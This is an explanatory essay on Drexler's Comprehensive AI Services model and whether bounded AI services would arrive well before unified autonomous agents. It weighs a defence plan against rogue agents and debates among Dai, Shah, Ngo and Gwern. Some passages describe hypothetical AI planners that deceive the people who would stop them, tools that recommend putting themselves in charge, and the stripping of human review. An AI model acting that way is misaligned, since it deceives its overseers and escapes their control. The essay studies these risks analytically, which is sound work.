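# Whether bounded AI services would arrive well before unified autonomous agents

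## The premise and the defence plan that rests on it

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of what form very capable artificial intelligence might take and in what order its parts might arrive. Eric Drexler proposed it in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at the University of Oxford. Most earlier writers on the dangers of advanced AI had pictured a single machine that improves itself, surpasses its makers and acts on its own goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this scenario at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Drexler proposed instead that superhuman ability would arrive as a growing number of separate services, and that people could use them to make the world safe from a machine like Bostrom's before anyone built one.

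The second half of that proposal depends on bounded services arriving well before unified autonomous agents, so that people have time to prepare. If the two arrive at about the same time, people won't have that time, however good the services are.

### Services and agents

An AI service is an AI system that delivers a bounded result for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Someone makes a request, the system works on it, and the job ends when the system returns a result.

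Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system is a mathematical function that maps a string of characters in one language to a string in another. To translate well, it needs a great deal of knowledge, such as chemistry for a chemistry textbook or some grasp of why people behave as they do for a novel, and there is no obvious point at which more knowledge stops helping. A translation system could therefore come to know more about the world than any human and translate better than any human can. Drexler calls performance far above the best humans at a task "superintelligent-level", or "SI-level", regardless of what kind of system achieves it.

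In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk that shares its title with his later report, Drexler (2018) asked whether a translation system with superintelligent ability and general knowledge of the world would be an agent. He thought it would not. Despite all it knows, the system has nothing to do between texts. Developers who want quality and economy will select for systems that spend their computation on the text they are translating, and Drexler infers that strong optimisation for a bounded task keeps a system on that task.

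Translation is a favourable example because it begins and ends with text and each job has a clear finish. Drexler expected many other tasks to follow the same pattern but left open how many. Guarding a computer network or a country fits less neatly because the work is ongoing.

The unified autonomous agent is at the other end of the range. It is a single AI system that pursues open-ended goals across many domains and over long periods without step-by-step direction. Drexler mostly calls it an "AGI agent" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), and the system he has in mind also rebuilds itself as it operates. The word "agent" on its own is broader. Drexler said in the talk that nobody has a sharp definition, and that he was inclined to use the word for any system that is best understood as directed toward goals and that plans and interacts with the world. By that definition a self-driving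 car is an agent, but it is also a service, since it takes a passenger to an address and stops. CAIS can include any number of agents like the car. The unified autonomous agent is different because its task has no built-in end and is not limited to a fixed domain. There are many intermediate cases between the two, and Drexler concedes that no clear line separates the safe services from the unsafe agents.

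A rogue agent is an autonomous agent that acts against the interests of those it affects, whether it pursues its own goals or those of the person using it.

Drexler argues that a collection of bounded services can amount to general intelligence if it includes the service of developing new services. No single component needs to be able to do everything. He treats general intelligence as an open-ended ability to acquire new abilities, which a collection has if it can build whatever it lacks. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), a set of slides for a workshop that January, says that comprehensiveness in CAIS plays the role that generality plays in AGI. Drexler pictures services as tiles covering the space of possible tasks. When a new task comes in, the system looks for a service close enough to do it. If the task falls into a gap, a training process makes a new service,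 which takes some data and computing the first time. If that process can't manage it, broader and slower research services search for a new design.

If the collection of services can do whatever the agent could do, people have less reason to build the agent, which is a large part of why Drexler expected services to come first. But such a collection could also build an agent, as Drexler says repeatedly. SI-level services would lower the barriers to making AGI agents, and because so many people want to make one, he thought it likely that somebody would succeed unless others actively prevented it. The defence therefore cannot rely on nobody trying, and it is unclear why those who want an agent would wait.

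### The argument for a prepared world

*Book Review* (2019), by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, restates the plan. Drexler assumes that someone will eventually build a self-improving general agent, if only for amusement, and that this could go as badly as Bostrom feared. He hopes that by then people will have a robust set of superintelligent services to help contain it, such as ones for detecting a rogue agent that is causing trouble and for planning how to get rid of it.

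Section 32 of the report contains the full argument, which has four steps. Drexler first claims that superintelligent-level capabilities can precede AGI agents. Developers already automate parts of AI research and use the results to make services, and he sees no reason this could not continue up to superintelligent-level services.

People could then apply such capabilities to defence. World order today depends on defensive services, from neighbourhood policing to military intelligence and arms control. These work imperfectly, partly because much of the equipment that states hold for defence can also be used to attack. A state that arms to protect itself therefore alarms its neighbours, who then arm too, a pattern known in international relations as the security dilemma. Drexler thought that SI-level design work could yield security systems that are impartial and purely defensive.

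The next step is unopposed preparation, his term for building defences before any agent exists that could interfere. He borrows the notion of a "superpower" from Bostrom, whose machine could take over because it was far better than the rest of civilisation combined at something decisive, such as hacking, strategy or inventing new technology. By that definition, at most one agent can hold a given superpower at a time, and being very capable is not enough to have one. If SI-level services are already at work throughout the world when the agent appears, it has no superpower, and the defenders would have had the chance to put enormous resources into their preparations.

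The last step is that a sufficiently strong defence constrains later agents whatever their goals. The plan is attractive because nobody has to work out how to give a superintelligent agent good goals before the world can be safe from one, or trust a single benevolent machine to run the world. Drexler thought that human values could not be defined in a way that people would generally accept, and he doubted that any actor could take control of the world without provoking other powerful actors to strike first.

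The argument depends mostly on the third step, and in particular on the word "unopposed". If an opponent of equal ability appears when the defences are half built, the defenders might still win, since they may have far more computers, money and people. But they would then be relying on superior resources, and the argument from preparation would no longer apply. Preparation needs time as well as capability, and the first step shows only that capability can come first.

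What would people do with the time? Drexler lists four pieces of work:

1. A design competition between attackers and defenders, which security specialists call red teams and blue teams. SI-level systems would invent attacks and countermeasures against each other in simulation. The simulations would favour the attackers in the quality of their methods while giving the defenders as large an advantage in quantity as they needed, so as to find out what it takes to block an attack with plenty to spare. Drexler wanted this search to come close to covering every technology that could ever exist, at least on paper.
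2. Early deployment. People would install the security systems that came out of the competition, with more equipment and computing than they strictly need, before there is a threat to meet.
3. Continuing surveillance of physical things. The aim is to collect enough information to put a reliable upper limit on what untrustworthy actors could physically do.
4. Continuing physical security measures, strong enough to forestall the threats that surveillance turns up. Crude measures might mean heavy intervention or strict limits on what anyone may possess. Drexler presumed that better design would allow milder ones.

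The parts of the plan would proceed at very different speeds. The design competition is mostly computation and could run as fast as the machines allow. Deployment needs factories, installers and budgets, and surveillance on the planned scale needs the consent, or at least the acquiescence, of powerful governments. Drexler explicitly sets aside what people would perceive, prefer and agree to, and grants that his sketch raises more questions than it can explore. He doesn't estimate how long the work would take.

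His one remark about software illustrates the difficulty. In response to the worry that a superintelligent hacker could get into anything, he points out that practical operating systems with mathematical proofs of their security already exist, and cites seL4, a small operating-system core. This shows that some software can be made very hard to attack. But almost none of the software in everyday use comes with such a proof, and replacing it would take a long time even with excellent help, so systems can go without a known defence for years.

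### Three readings of the premise

The defence plan depends on the services-first premise, which holds that security services strong enough to protect the world will exist well before anyone deploys dangerous general agents. It is hard to find Drexler committing to exactly this. In Section 29 of the report, he writes that broad, SI-level services "will (or readily could)" precede SI-level agents, and he uses the same phrase elsewhere. "Will" makes a forecast, while "readily could" describes an option that people might or might not take. His headings for the defence argument use "can" and "could". He is firmer in the afterword, where he calls it a robust conclusion that, whatever one thinks about the eventual development of agents, one should expect increasingly general SI-level services to precede them. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later restatement in his newsletter AI Prospects,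 says only that people can steer superintelligent-level capabilities through structured workflows, without autonomous agents that have agendas of their own. One could accept that claim and still expect the agents to come first.

It helps to separate three claims that all of this wording can support.

The weak claim is that some narrow superhuman systems come before general agents. Drexler already had examples in 2018, including AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games. The claim is easy to accept but gives the defence plan very little support, because superhuman skill at Go does not protect anyone.

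The strong claim, which is the services-first premise proper, is that adequate security services come first by a useful margin. Unlike the weak claim, it requires the services to be good enough at protection and the gap to be long enough to use. Even the afterword's version doesn't meet the second requirement, because services could arrive first and still leave too little time to build a defence with them.

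The conditional claim is that people could arrange for this order if they chose to. It may well be true even if the strong claim is false. Laboratories might, for example, hold back their agents, or give defenders a new capability before selling it to the public. But anyone who relies on the conditional claim has to say who would hold back, for how long, and what happens if somebody refuses to join. Drexler presents his model both as a description of how developers already work and as advice to continue that way. He considers this match fortunate because people adopt safety measures more readily when the measures suit the way they work. That seems right as far as it goes, but combining description with advice also makes it easy to mistake evidence about how developers build services today for evidence that a long gap lies ahead.

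### Four intervals

Whether the strong claim holds depends on a few lengths of time. A computer security service that finds flaws in software is a convenient example.

The defensive window is the time from when defenders first have a capable security service until others first use equal capability dangerously. In the example, it lasts from the day defenders can run the flaw-finder on the programs they look after until the day somebody else uses an equally good tool to break in.

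How soon it closes depends partly on the conversion lag, the time needed to turn a capable model or set of services into an autonomous agent. Turning a system that reports a flaw when asked into one that picks its own targets and works unsupervised until it succeeds might take years of research or a few days of ordinary programming. The timing also depends on the diffusion lag, the time between a capability first existing in one laboratory and becoming available to anyone. A laboratory may keep its best flaw-finding system to itself for a while, but others can catch up, and some may publish their models for anyone to download.

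The two lags need not follow one after the other. A laboratory can turn its own model into an agent long before outsiders have anything comparable. A criminal can do a good deal of harm with a plain service by giving it one bounded job at a time, in which case the window closes without anyone turning the service into an agent. Drexler counts this among the risks of his own model, and his list of services he expects people to develop includes both computer hacking and computer security.

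The last interval is build time, the time defenders need to turn a capable service into protection that is installed and working. For a single software flaw, it runs from the flaw's discovery until a tested repair is running on the affected machines. For the surveillance and physical security in Drexler's plan, it would also include construction and diplomacy. Preparation stays unopposed only if the build time fits inside the defensive window, and build times differ so much that the same window could be ample for repairing a web browser but far too short for securing a power grid.

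## Why services were expected to come first

How long the defensive window lasts depends on what delays agents once good services exist. Drexler's report never makes the case for a delay in one place, so readers have to assemble it from three of his arguments and one that the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah supplied while trying to make sense of the report. Some of these are only reasons to expect services early. Defenders gain time only if agents are also hard to build or there is little demand for them.

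### Automating research one task at a time

Drexler starts from how people do AI research, which consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as inventing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and laying out chips. None of these tasks needs a system that can do everything. If advances in AI make it possible to automate all human tasks step by step, AI will also come to automate the parts of AI research that people still do, and each automated part speeds up work on the rest. By 2017 researchers already had programs that searched for better network architectures and learning rules, though people still had to define what the programs searched through.

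The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in the 1960s that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". In Drexler's account, the feedback runs through the whole research process, not inside one machine that rewrites itself. The process could produce an agent but doesn't need one to run.

Drexler's most direct argument about timing is in Section 11. In the usual runaway scenario, which he argues against, a machine first becomes good at improving AI and then, through those improvements, acquires the skills to seize control. Whoever has a system at the first stage could use it in an ordinary laboratory to develop services before it has those later skills.

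This argument gives good reason to expect services before agents, but little reason to expect a long gap between them, because faster feedback shortens the time between stages. Drexler accepts that progress of this kind could be extremely rapid, and he warns in his overview that extreme risks could arise more quickly than people expect. A laboratory that can produce ten years' worth of services in one year can presumably also speed up the remaining steps to agents.

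### What an agent would be worth

Many people thought AGI agents were more or less unavoidable, either because self-improving AI would turn into an agent by itself or because an agent would be too useful to resist. Drexler answers the first argument with his account of research and the second in Section 12, "AGI agents offer no compelling value".

Drexler argues that people want AI systems for particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem. No single task needs every competence, so a unified agent would add nothing once services covered the whole range. It would also be a worse product, because engineers can test separate components, reuse the ones that work and set rival systems to criticise each other's proposals, all of which is harder inside one opaque system. Drexler concludes that military and economic competition do not in themselves give people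 a reason to build such agents. Scientific curiosity and the long-standing ambition to build them do, but he considers these weaker motives.

Drexler grants that competition might push people to hand over tactical decisions in markets and on battlefields, because machines decide faster. He argues that people have little reason to give up control of strategic decisions, where the stakes are higher, speed matters less and they can evaluate the advice they get.

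The argument applies in full only once services are comprehensive. Before then, an agent that can do an unfamiliar job imperfectly may well be the cheapest way to get it done, and the defence plan depends on there being no dangerous agents in that earlier period either. Weak incentives reduce the number of people who build agents, but Drexler expected that somebody would try anyway. He thought that highly adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as making money, would present particularly difficult problems.

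### The missing breakthroughs

Drexler comes closest to explaining a delay in a few lines on pages 75 to 77. He writes that people widely regard the AGI model as requiring "conceptual breakthroughs", and then, in a list comparing the two models, that AGI requires them and CAIS does not. Services can develop from ordinary research as it becomes more automated. If agents depend on an idea that nobody has had yet, they can't be built until someone has it, which could take decades.

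He doesn't name the missing idea, but he argues in Section 13 that the agent is more complicated than the services. A single autonomous, self-modifying system would have to do everything that a full set of services does, including the research and development. Calling this "self-improvement" obscures how much work is involved but doesn't reduce it.

In 2019, the computer engineer Wei Dai tried to work out why Drexler expected agents to arrive later than services. His best guess was that Drexler thought agents would need further breakthroughs. He observed that most of the report's arguments show only that agents won't come earlier than services, not that they will come later. He also couldn't see why it would be so complicated to connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out. Drexler's claim covers the breakthroughs needed to use an agent safely as well as those needed to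 build one, but a careless builder could proceed without the safety breakthroughs. The claim is also in some tension with Drexler's account of research, because if services automate AI development, people can use them to look for the missing breakthroughs.

The services-first premise would be strong if agents needed a distant breakthrough, but the report gives little reason to think they do beyond the complexity argument and a remark about what other people believed.

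### Training that ends with the episode

Shah, discussing the report with Dai, argued more specifically that the techniques of the time all produced systems that optimise over a bounded period. A program that learns a game by reinforcement, meaning trial and reward, gets its score only for what happens within one episode, so this kind of training does not select for plans whose benefits come years later. Researchers knew how to build bounded systems and connect them, but it was unclear how they would build a system that plans over very long periods. Shah suggested that this might be what Drexler meant by conceptual breakthroughs.

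He illustrated the idea with a pair of services. One runs for an hour and returns a plan for a long task, and the other carries out the plan's next step. Both are bounded, but together they can work on something that takes years. Dai replied that the plan could contain everything people fear from an agent. Even with only an hour to run, a planner asked for a way to cure cancer might return a plan that involved deceiving the people who would try to stop it.

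Shah conceded that he had put the point wrongly. The long-range optimisation had moved up from the service into the plan. He still felt that this made the problem easier, since people can read a plan, but he admitted that he couldn't really say why. He also allowed that, as an exception, heavy reinforcement learning in a very complex environment might produce a long-range planner, because nothing else would do well there.

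Bounded training is therefore a reason to doubt that long-range agents would appear by accident, but it would do much less to stop someone from building one deliberately.

### Who accepted the order

Several people who rejected much of Drexler's picture agreed with him that services would come first. Shah expected comprehensive services before an AGI agent, because systems built from separate parts tend to be available sooner and to work with less computing power. He also expected a single integrated system to outperform them at most tasks once people could build one. Two years later, he described a continuing process in which structured collections of parts handle the most complex tasks that anyone can automate at a given time. As data and computing power grow, integrated systems take over those tasks, and the collections move on to harder ones. He expected this to continue until a little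 past human level and declined to guess what would happen after that.

Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, was broadly sympathetic to the claim that services would be able to replace people at most cognitively difficult jobs significantly before anyone developed a single superhuman AGI. His own reason was that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on examples, might keep succeeding wherever data is plentiful without ever producing general reasoning. A system could learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases, without understanding the law as they do. If the same happened in most professions, society would change enormously before AI became dangerous in the way safety researchers usually discuss. The gap between services and AGI would last only as long as learning stayed narrow. Ngo also thought the services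 model was a better guide to the early steps towards the period that worried him most than to that period itself.

In 2022 Peter McCluskey, an investor who blogs about AI, expected human-level services to arrive months to a decade before human-level systems with broad goals. This estimate rested on mildly optimistic assumptions about how responsible the leading developers would be. He found Drexler convincing when reading him, but sympathised with the opposite view when he read the critics.

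McCluskey reasoned largely by analogy. The owner of a small pizza company can dictate every recipe, but an owner with thousands of employees has to let them make decisions, and the company starts to act a little like an agent. McCluskey thought people would be similarly tempted to let AI systems make decisions, and guessed, without much confidence, that they would put off the risky parts until the systems were superhuman. He also pointed to chess, where partnerships of humans and computers fitted Drexler's model fairly well for about a decade before the human became mostly a liability. He took this as a sign that services are a stopgap, though they might give people some extra time.

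McCluskey mostly accepted another writer's suggestion that intelligence is the hard part and agency is more like writing a prompt, the text instructions that a user gives a model. This supports the view that services would come before agents, since the hard part has to come first. But the gap between them would last only as long as everyone with a capable model chose not to write the prompt, so his hope rested on who the developers were. Drexler's analysis assumed that relatively responsible organisations would have services well before anyone else could build something equally powerful, and in 2019 McCluskey had already identified this assumption as one of its weakest parts.

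### Drexler's review in 2023

A month after Drexler's report appeared, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model that learned from a large body of text by predicting what comes next. By 2023 OpenAI had released GPT-4, and Drexler reviewed most of his report section by section. He judged that the report's abstract model fitted reality quite well, even though the technology had diverged far from anything he had anticipated.

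Drexler had pictured a separate specialised system for each service, but a single language model could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He saw no conflict with the services model, because developers can adapt a general model to a particular job with further training or a suitable prompt, and often get better or cheaper results. But a general agent looks easier to build if one system can have such broad abilities, and Drexler wrote that language models undercut his argument about complexity significantly, though not decisively.

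In his comment on the value of agents, he wrote that the world so far seemed to be one of AI services, but that language models made it seem that general agents might be more directly within reach than people had thought. He now thought general agents would likely be developed, even though services had made them less valuable.

The argument from automated research held up best in this review. Developers were using language models to generate training data for other language models and to provide feedback during training, much as Drexler had described. The strongly recursive form, in which AI research largely drives itself, had not yet occurred.

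Drexler also still knew of no persuasive case that a powerful unitary agent would be more useful or safer than an equally capable set of task-focused systems. He blamed the continuing interest in such agents on inertia, convenient anthropomorphism and bragging rights. He may be right about what people ought to want, but his argument had become much weaker as a forecast, since he also observed that research groups aspired to build unitary superintelligent agents while warning of the dangers.

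Drexler didn't explicitly withdraw his claim that unified agents depend on a distant breakthrough, but little of it remains. The claim is hard to maintain alongside his later statement that such agents look more accessible than before.

He did not discuss Shah's argument about bounded horizons, but two of his comments bear on it. Language models acquire broad knowledge and skills with little or no learning through action, so developers have less need for the extensive reinforcement learning that Shah thought might produce a long-range planner. But a model without goals can readily act as if it had them, and can propose plans for world conquest when prompted. Training can therefore stay bounded while a user supplies the long-range goal. Language models thus most weakened the two arguments that might have justified expecting a long gap.

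The review skipped Sections 26 to 37, which Drexler considered outside its focus or too broad and forward-looking to summarise. These include Section 32, which contains the plan for unopposed preparation. Drexler had changed his mind about how close general agents were, but he did not revisit the plan, which depended on their being some way off.

### Later statements

In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, credits Drexler with intuiting before ChatGPT that people would first encounter truly powerful AI as a collection of improving services rather than as an inscrutable independent agent. That seems fair, but it doesn't establish how long before unified agents those services would arrive.

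Drexler published a dozen essays in *AI Prospects* between June 2024 and June 2025, mostly about what people could do with advanced AI, from writing flawless software to avoiding an arms race. The last, *Orchestrating Intelligence*, touches on agents. By then developers were calling a growing range of products "agentic", and Drexler interpreted the trend as a form of specialisation, in which some models coordinate others that have narrower jobs. By his original definitions, such an arrangement is a service if its task is bounded. With an open-ended goal, it would be very close to the planner and executor that Dai had worried about, so the spread of these arrangements does not clearly favour either side.

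Drexler returned to the question in his *Framework* essay for AI Prospects, arguing that people expect a unified agent because every intelligence they have known evolved, and evolution preserves only creatures that preserve themselves. Developers select AI models for how well they perform tasks, so a drive to survive need not come with the intelligence. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, by someone who has followed his work for more than a decade, describes a deep rejection of anthropomorphism as central to his thinking. This rejection helps explain why he treats unified agents as an optional product. He writes only that they "may be developed" and gives no date or odds, because he sees his work as analyzing options rather than making predictions.

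In the essay, Drexler also offers a different answer to the shortage of time, arguing that a late turn to defence could still work. Analysts can prepare plans before their leaders want them, and when circumstances force a change of policy, AI-driven design and production could deploy defensive systems quickly enough, and on a large enough scale, to make attack pointless. This depends less on long preparation than on a very short build time, which he does not estimate.

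## Why agents might follow almost at once

If the first dangerous agent arrived along with the services, defenders would have no time to prepare unopposed, however quickly they could build. Wei Dai raised this possibility in 2019, in an online discussion of Drexler's report, when he asked where the period of unopposed preparation was supposed to come from. Services that could design a worldwide defence could also design an agent. Anyone who wanted an agent could connect existing services or hire services to do the engineering, and Dai saw no reason for that person to wait. Agents would then appear at almost the same time as SI-level services.

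Drexler agreed that services could build such an agent, so the disagreement is about how soon somebody would use them to do it. The first step of the defence argument is that powerful services can precede agents, which would be true even if services came only a week earlier. Dai thought that unless they came significantly earlier, the whole argument either failed or held only on a reading that made it strategically irrelevant.

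### The exchange with Shah

Drexler's answer to the question of motive was that an agent would add nothing to what services could do. Dai replied that an agent finished before the defences were ready might let its builder take over the world, and that many people would find this a compelling reason to hurry. If he is right, preparation could bring the danger sooner, because once defenders visibly start building, anyone who hopes to gain power through an agent has to finish before they do.

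Rohin Shah tried to answer as he thought Drexler would. Services could do any task an agent could, so an agent built in a hurry would not be much more capable than existing services and could not take over. People might seize power with services alone, but Shah took Drexler to be arguing only about accidents with agents, not deliberate misuse.

Dai responded that if agents were hardly more capable than AI services, no special defence against them would be needed. Drexler could have described how police and armies would deal with people who use AI services, and added that the same methods would work on agents. Since Drexler devoted a whole section to preparing for agents, Dai inferred that he thought they needed special effort. But if agents are that much more formidable, Dai argued, somebody has a strong motive to build one early.

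Shah explained Section 32 partly by its history. He believed that Drexler expected agents to be little better than services, but that many people, including Shah, had kept telling him a single system trained as a whole would outperform a collection of parts. On this account, Drexler wrote the section in response, granting their premise for the sake of argument and trying to show that a prepared world could contain even a superior agent. This explains why the section exists, but it gives no reason to expect a delay between services and agents. Anyone who grants that agents would perform better also has to accept that people would have a motive to build them.

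They then discussed what might cause a delay, mainly the missing breakthroughs and the bounded training described in the previous section. Dai pointed out that in 2019 researchers didn't know how to do many things, including much of what comprehensive services would require, and asked why the idea needed for long-range planning should come last. Shah shared the intuition that this problem was more fundamentally hard but couldn't say where the intuition came from. In any case, Dai had assumed that a long-range planner would be one of the services, since Drexler's report discusses strategic planning as a service.

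Shah also doubted that Drexler would call a planner connected to an executor an AGI agent. Drexler had in mind a single opaque system trained entirely towards one long-term goal. The connected pair works towards whatever somebody asks the planner for, and people can read the plan before it is carried out. Shah admitted that this did not clearly solve any major problem. A builder in a hurry can skip reading the plan, and Dai imagined one who removed the parts of the planner that made its plans suitable for people and optimised it to write for machines instead. Shah hoped that people would keep such safeguards if they were easy enough to become standard practice. Even if most people did, the defence plan would still have to cope with those who didn't.

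Long-range strategic planning might be among the last services to arrive, which could delay agents. This argument for a delay held up better in the exchange than others did, and Dai found it plausible, though he noted that Drexler hadn't argued for it. If planning did arrive late, defenders would have excellent tools for design and security for some time before anyone had an AI capable of long-range strategy. That period might still be short, because a human can supply the strategy, and an agent that is far ahead in other ways can do great damage with a mediocre plan.

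Shah eventually agreed that the delay was an important crux and that the arguments for it were not strong enough that everyone should accept Drexler's position.

### How much stronger an agent would have to be

Dai's dilemma is weaker than it looks. Even if an agent is no more capable than the services available to everyone else, its goals could make it more dangerous than a person using those services. Human criminals fear prison, get tired and need accomplices who may betray them. An agent with an open-ended goal might have none of these weaknesses and could run in many copies. Police methods that work well enough on people might not work on it, so a special defence could make sense even against an agent of ordinary ability.

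This reply answers the charge that Section 32 is unnecessary, but it also implies that a dangerous agent could appear sooner. If an agent is dangerous only because of its goals, it needs no ability that the services lack, so its builder need not wait for further advances. The defenders would have to rely on outnumbering it. Drexler expects that they will, arguing in Section 33 that any particular system will exist among many others with greater combined abilities. But superior numbers help less than in an open contest when an attacker needs to succeed only once, for example by exploiting a single unrepaired flaw in a widely used program.

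Now suppose instead that an agent would be much more capable than the services. People would then have a strong motive to build one, but agents could still arrive very late. People have had strong motives to build fusion power stations for decades and still don't have them. A strong motive shortens the delay, but Dai's conclusion follows only if the delay was already short. His question about connecting services therefore matters more than the dilemma.

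The motive also has limits, because someone who wants to rule the world gains nothing from an agent that takes power for itself. A careful conspirator would have to solve the problem of controlling the agent first, though an overconfident one would not. The first people able to build an agent would also be those with the best services. Drexler allows in Section 34 that steeply accelerating progress could open wide gaps between competing groups and leave strong capabilities with one leader. If that leader chose not to build an agent, it could prepare unopposed for as long as its lead lasted, even if turning its services into an agent would take only an afternoon. That time would depend on a long diffusion lag and the leader's restraint. Everyone else would also have to trust the leader, since Drexler accepts that such a gap could give it a decisive strategic advantage.

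Another participant in the discussion thought that services might delay agents by drawing money and researchers away from them. This could happen while the two kinds of work are separate, but the effect disappears if work on services also produces most of the parts of an agent. The same participant worried that once there was a superintelligent coordinator of services, building an agent might take only a small final step.

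### Ngo's trade-off

Dai assumed the services would exist and asked what people would do with them. Ngo doubted that the services could be both safe and good enough. He summed up his objections as a trade-off: the more powerful each service is, the harder it is to make sure it is safe on its own, but weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo's case against weak services is that many complex tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep in mind a general impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations and essays, drew on much of what he knew, and changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. He accepted that a powerful AI system might have modules, but argued that people aren't clever enough to work out the best ones, so a system that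 learns its own internal structure will outperform one whose parts have to make sense to its designers. The learned modules would not be services in Drexler's sense, because a service performs a specific, known task. If they did count as services, Ngo said, so would each lobe of the human brain, and the combined services would be unsafe in all the standard ways.

People use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many powerful services also need similar faculties, it is probably more efficient to build these once, in one system, and more efficient still if that system can learn new tasks quickly without retraining. Developers who built such a system would have made the kind of AGI that safety researchers were worried about.

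One compromise would be many weak modules and one overseer that assigns them work. Ngo thought the overseer would need broad knowledge of the world and superhuman planning, and probably training episodes of arbitrary length, since it would have to follow complex plans through to the end. An overseer directed towards a goal could use all the modules to pursue it. He guessed Drexler would want to build the overseer out of bounded services as well. If so, they would still disagree about how well divided systems can compete.

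In emails to Shah, who published extracts with his permission, Drexler argued that an agent must combine its abilities through some mechanism, and that engineers can use the same mechanism to combine services. He also expected few direct links between subjects such as organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek, and attributed this to the tasks themselves rather than to the limits of human minds. Shah suspected that it did reflect those limits but didn't know how to argue the point. He was more confident that integrating services more closely to improve performance would make them harder to inspect, and so remove the safety advantage of having separate parts.

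Someone else in the discussion suggested connecting the internal layers of two neural networks that do different jobs, then seeing how strong training makes the connections. If a program that plays Mario helped with translating Greek, the tasks would overlap more than Drexler thought. Large language models show that one network can hold many skills, but they are not quite this experiment because they don't show how much the skills help each other.

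The trade-off affects the defensive window because any security service falls somewhere on Ngo's scale. A service that protects unfamiliar software from unfamiliar attacks seems to need considerable general ability. If so, the first adequate one will already have much of what an agent needs, and the conversion lag will be short. If a narrow system is adequate, defenders could be protected while agents are still far off. On Ngo's argument, then, a long gap is possible only for kinds of protection that narrow systems can provide.

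He did expect agents to outcompete services in the long run, because they would have a more efficient internal structure and would work harder at improving themselves. He didn't want to depend on global coordination to stop people from building them. In his summary of Drexler's views, services would make such prevention much easier, through surveillance and better coordination, if governments had the political will.

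### The pressure to turn tools into agents

Dai's early builder wants power, but Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that ordinary customers and competitors would be enough to push developers toward agents. The essay responds to the idea of "tool AI", which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in 2011. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one to a driver, who can ignore it. A tool calculates which action would best achieve some aim and displays the result, while an agent makes the same calculation and carries out the action. Karnofsky found it reassuring that programmers can separate calculating from acting and leave the acting to people. But if the two steps are so easy to separate, they may be just as easy to join, and the conversion lag would then be only the time it takes to replace the display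 with a command.

Gwern's economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that the slowest step of a process limits the gain from speeding up the others. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time a trading program takes to make a decision, improving the program can at most double the speed of the whole process. Removing the supervisor also speeds up decisions by a larger factor as the program improves. If the program and the supervisor each take one second, removing the supervisor makes decisions twice as fast. If the program later needs only a tenth of a second, removing the supervisor cuts the total from 1.1 seconds to 0.1, which makes decisions eleven times as fast. The temptation to remove people is therefore greatest when the services are at their best, which is also when the defence plan needs everyone to hold back.

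People may also contribute less as they get used to following the machine's advice. Gwern cites the US Air Force, which struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and describes signs that operational pressure was leading the remaining overseers to approve decisions without properly reviewing them. Ngo expected something similar in business, where a company would have no reason to keep a chief executive who could no longer improve on one AI system's strategy or another's execution of it. The company might then merge the systems and give the combined system an unbounded goal, such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

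Gwern allows that regulation, unusual circumstances and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some fields. A recent restatement of the commercial argument, *Aren't AIs just tools?* on the site If Anyone Builds It, says more bluntly that laboratories are trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it. Drexler has written little in reply. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, though written by an admirer, says one topic missing from his work is when people would want agents even though they had other kinds of powerful systems.

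Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent as well as more useful. A system that can choose what to do can choose which examples to learn from, how long to think about a hard problem, when to consult a database and how to improve its own design. An image classifier that has seen 99 dogs and one cat will learn more from another cat than from another dog, and will do better if it can ask for one. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves in human games and then rose from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent should do at least as well as a tool because it can always decline to act, provided that it has enough data to learn when acting is useless. However, agents are harder to build and may need far more computation to train. Gwern concludes that relying on tools is a highly unstable equilibrium.

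Shah answered that comprehensive services could have the same benefits without becoming an agent. One service can select training data for another, and a third can search for better designs, so the collection keeps improving although no part of it improves itself. This seems right about most of Gwern's examples. A classifier that requests more pictures of cats is still classifying pictures, and AlphaGo stops when the game is over. These systems are agents in the sense that they choose actions, but none has an open-ended goal. Gwern's evidence shows that choosing actions makes systems better, but it does not show that the best systems will pursue goals across many domains for years.

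Yet Shah agreed with Gwern's conclusion, because he expected large gains from removing the boundaries between services. His answer also doesn't address the economic argument. Taking people out of the loop doesn't by itself make a system's goal open-ended, but some of the most profitable goals, such as making money, have no natural end.

*Tools want to become agents* describes how an agent could arise even if nobody wanted one in advance. Someone asks a planning tool for the most effective way to reach a goal with the resources at hand. Those resources include the AI system itself, which may be cleverer than anyone else available, so the best plan may well be to put it in charge. The user can refuse, but would then have to accept a plan that the tool rates as worse.

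Defenders are under the same pressure. Another participant suggested that AI police built as services might be less effective than police who are agents, and Shah thought this likely. He considered watching surveillance data a bounded task that people were already automating, but was less sure about dealing with threats that evade surveillance. He hoped that people could divide even police work into parts that no longer looked like the work of an agent. If they can't, the defenders themselves will have to build agents before their defence is complete, contrary to the order that the services-first premise requires.

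### What each side would expect to see

Both sides expected bounded systems to do useful work and somebody to build agents eventually, so neither outcome would show which side is right. They disagree most clearly about how long it takes to turn a capable model into an agent. If agents need a conceptual breakthrough, a capable model should stay a tool for years despite serious efforts to make it autonomous. If Dai is right, people should manage the conversion in days or months, using ordinary software around the same model, and small groups should be able to do it as well as large laboratories.

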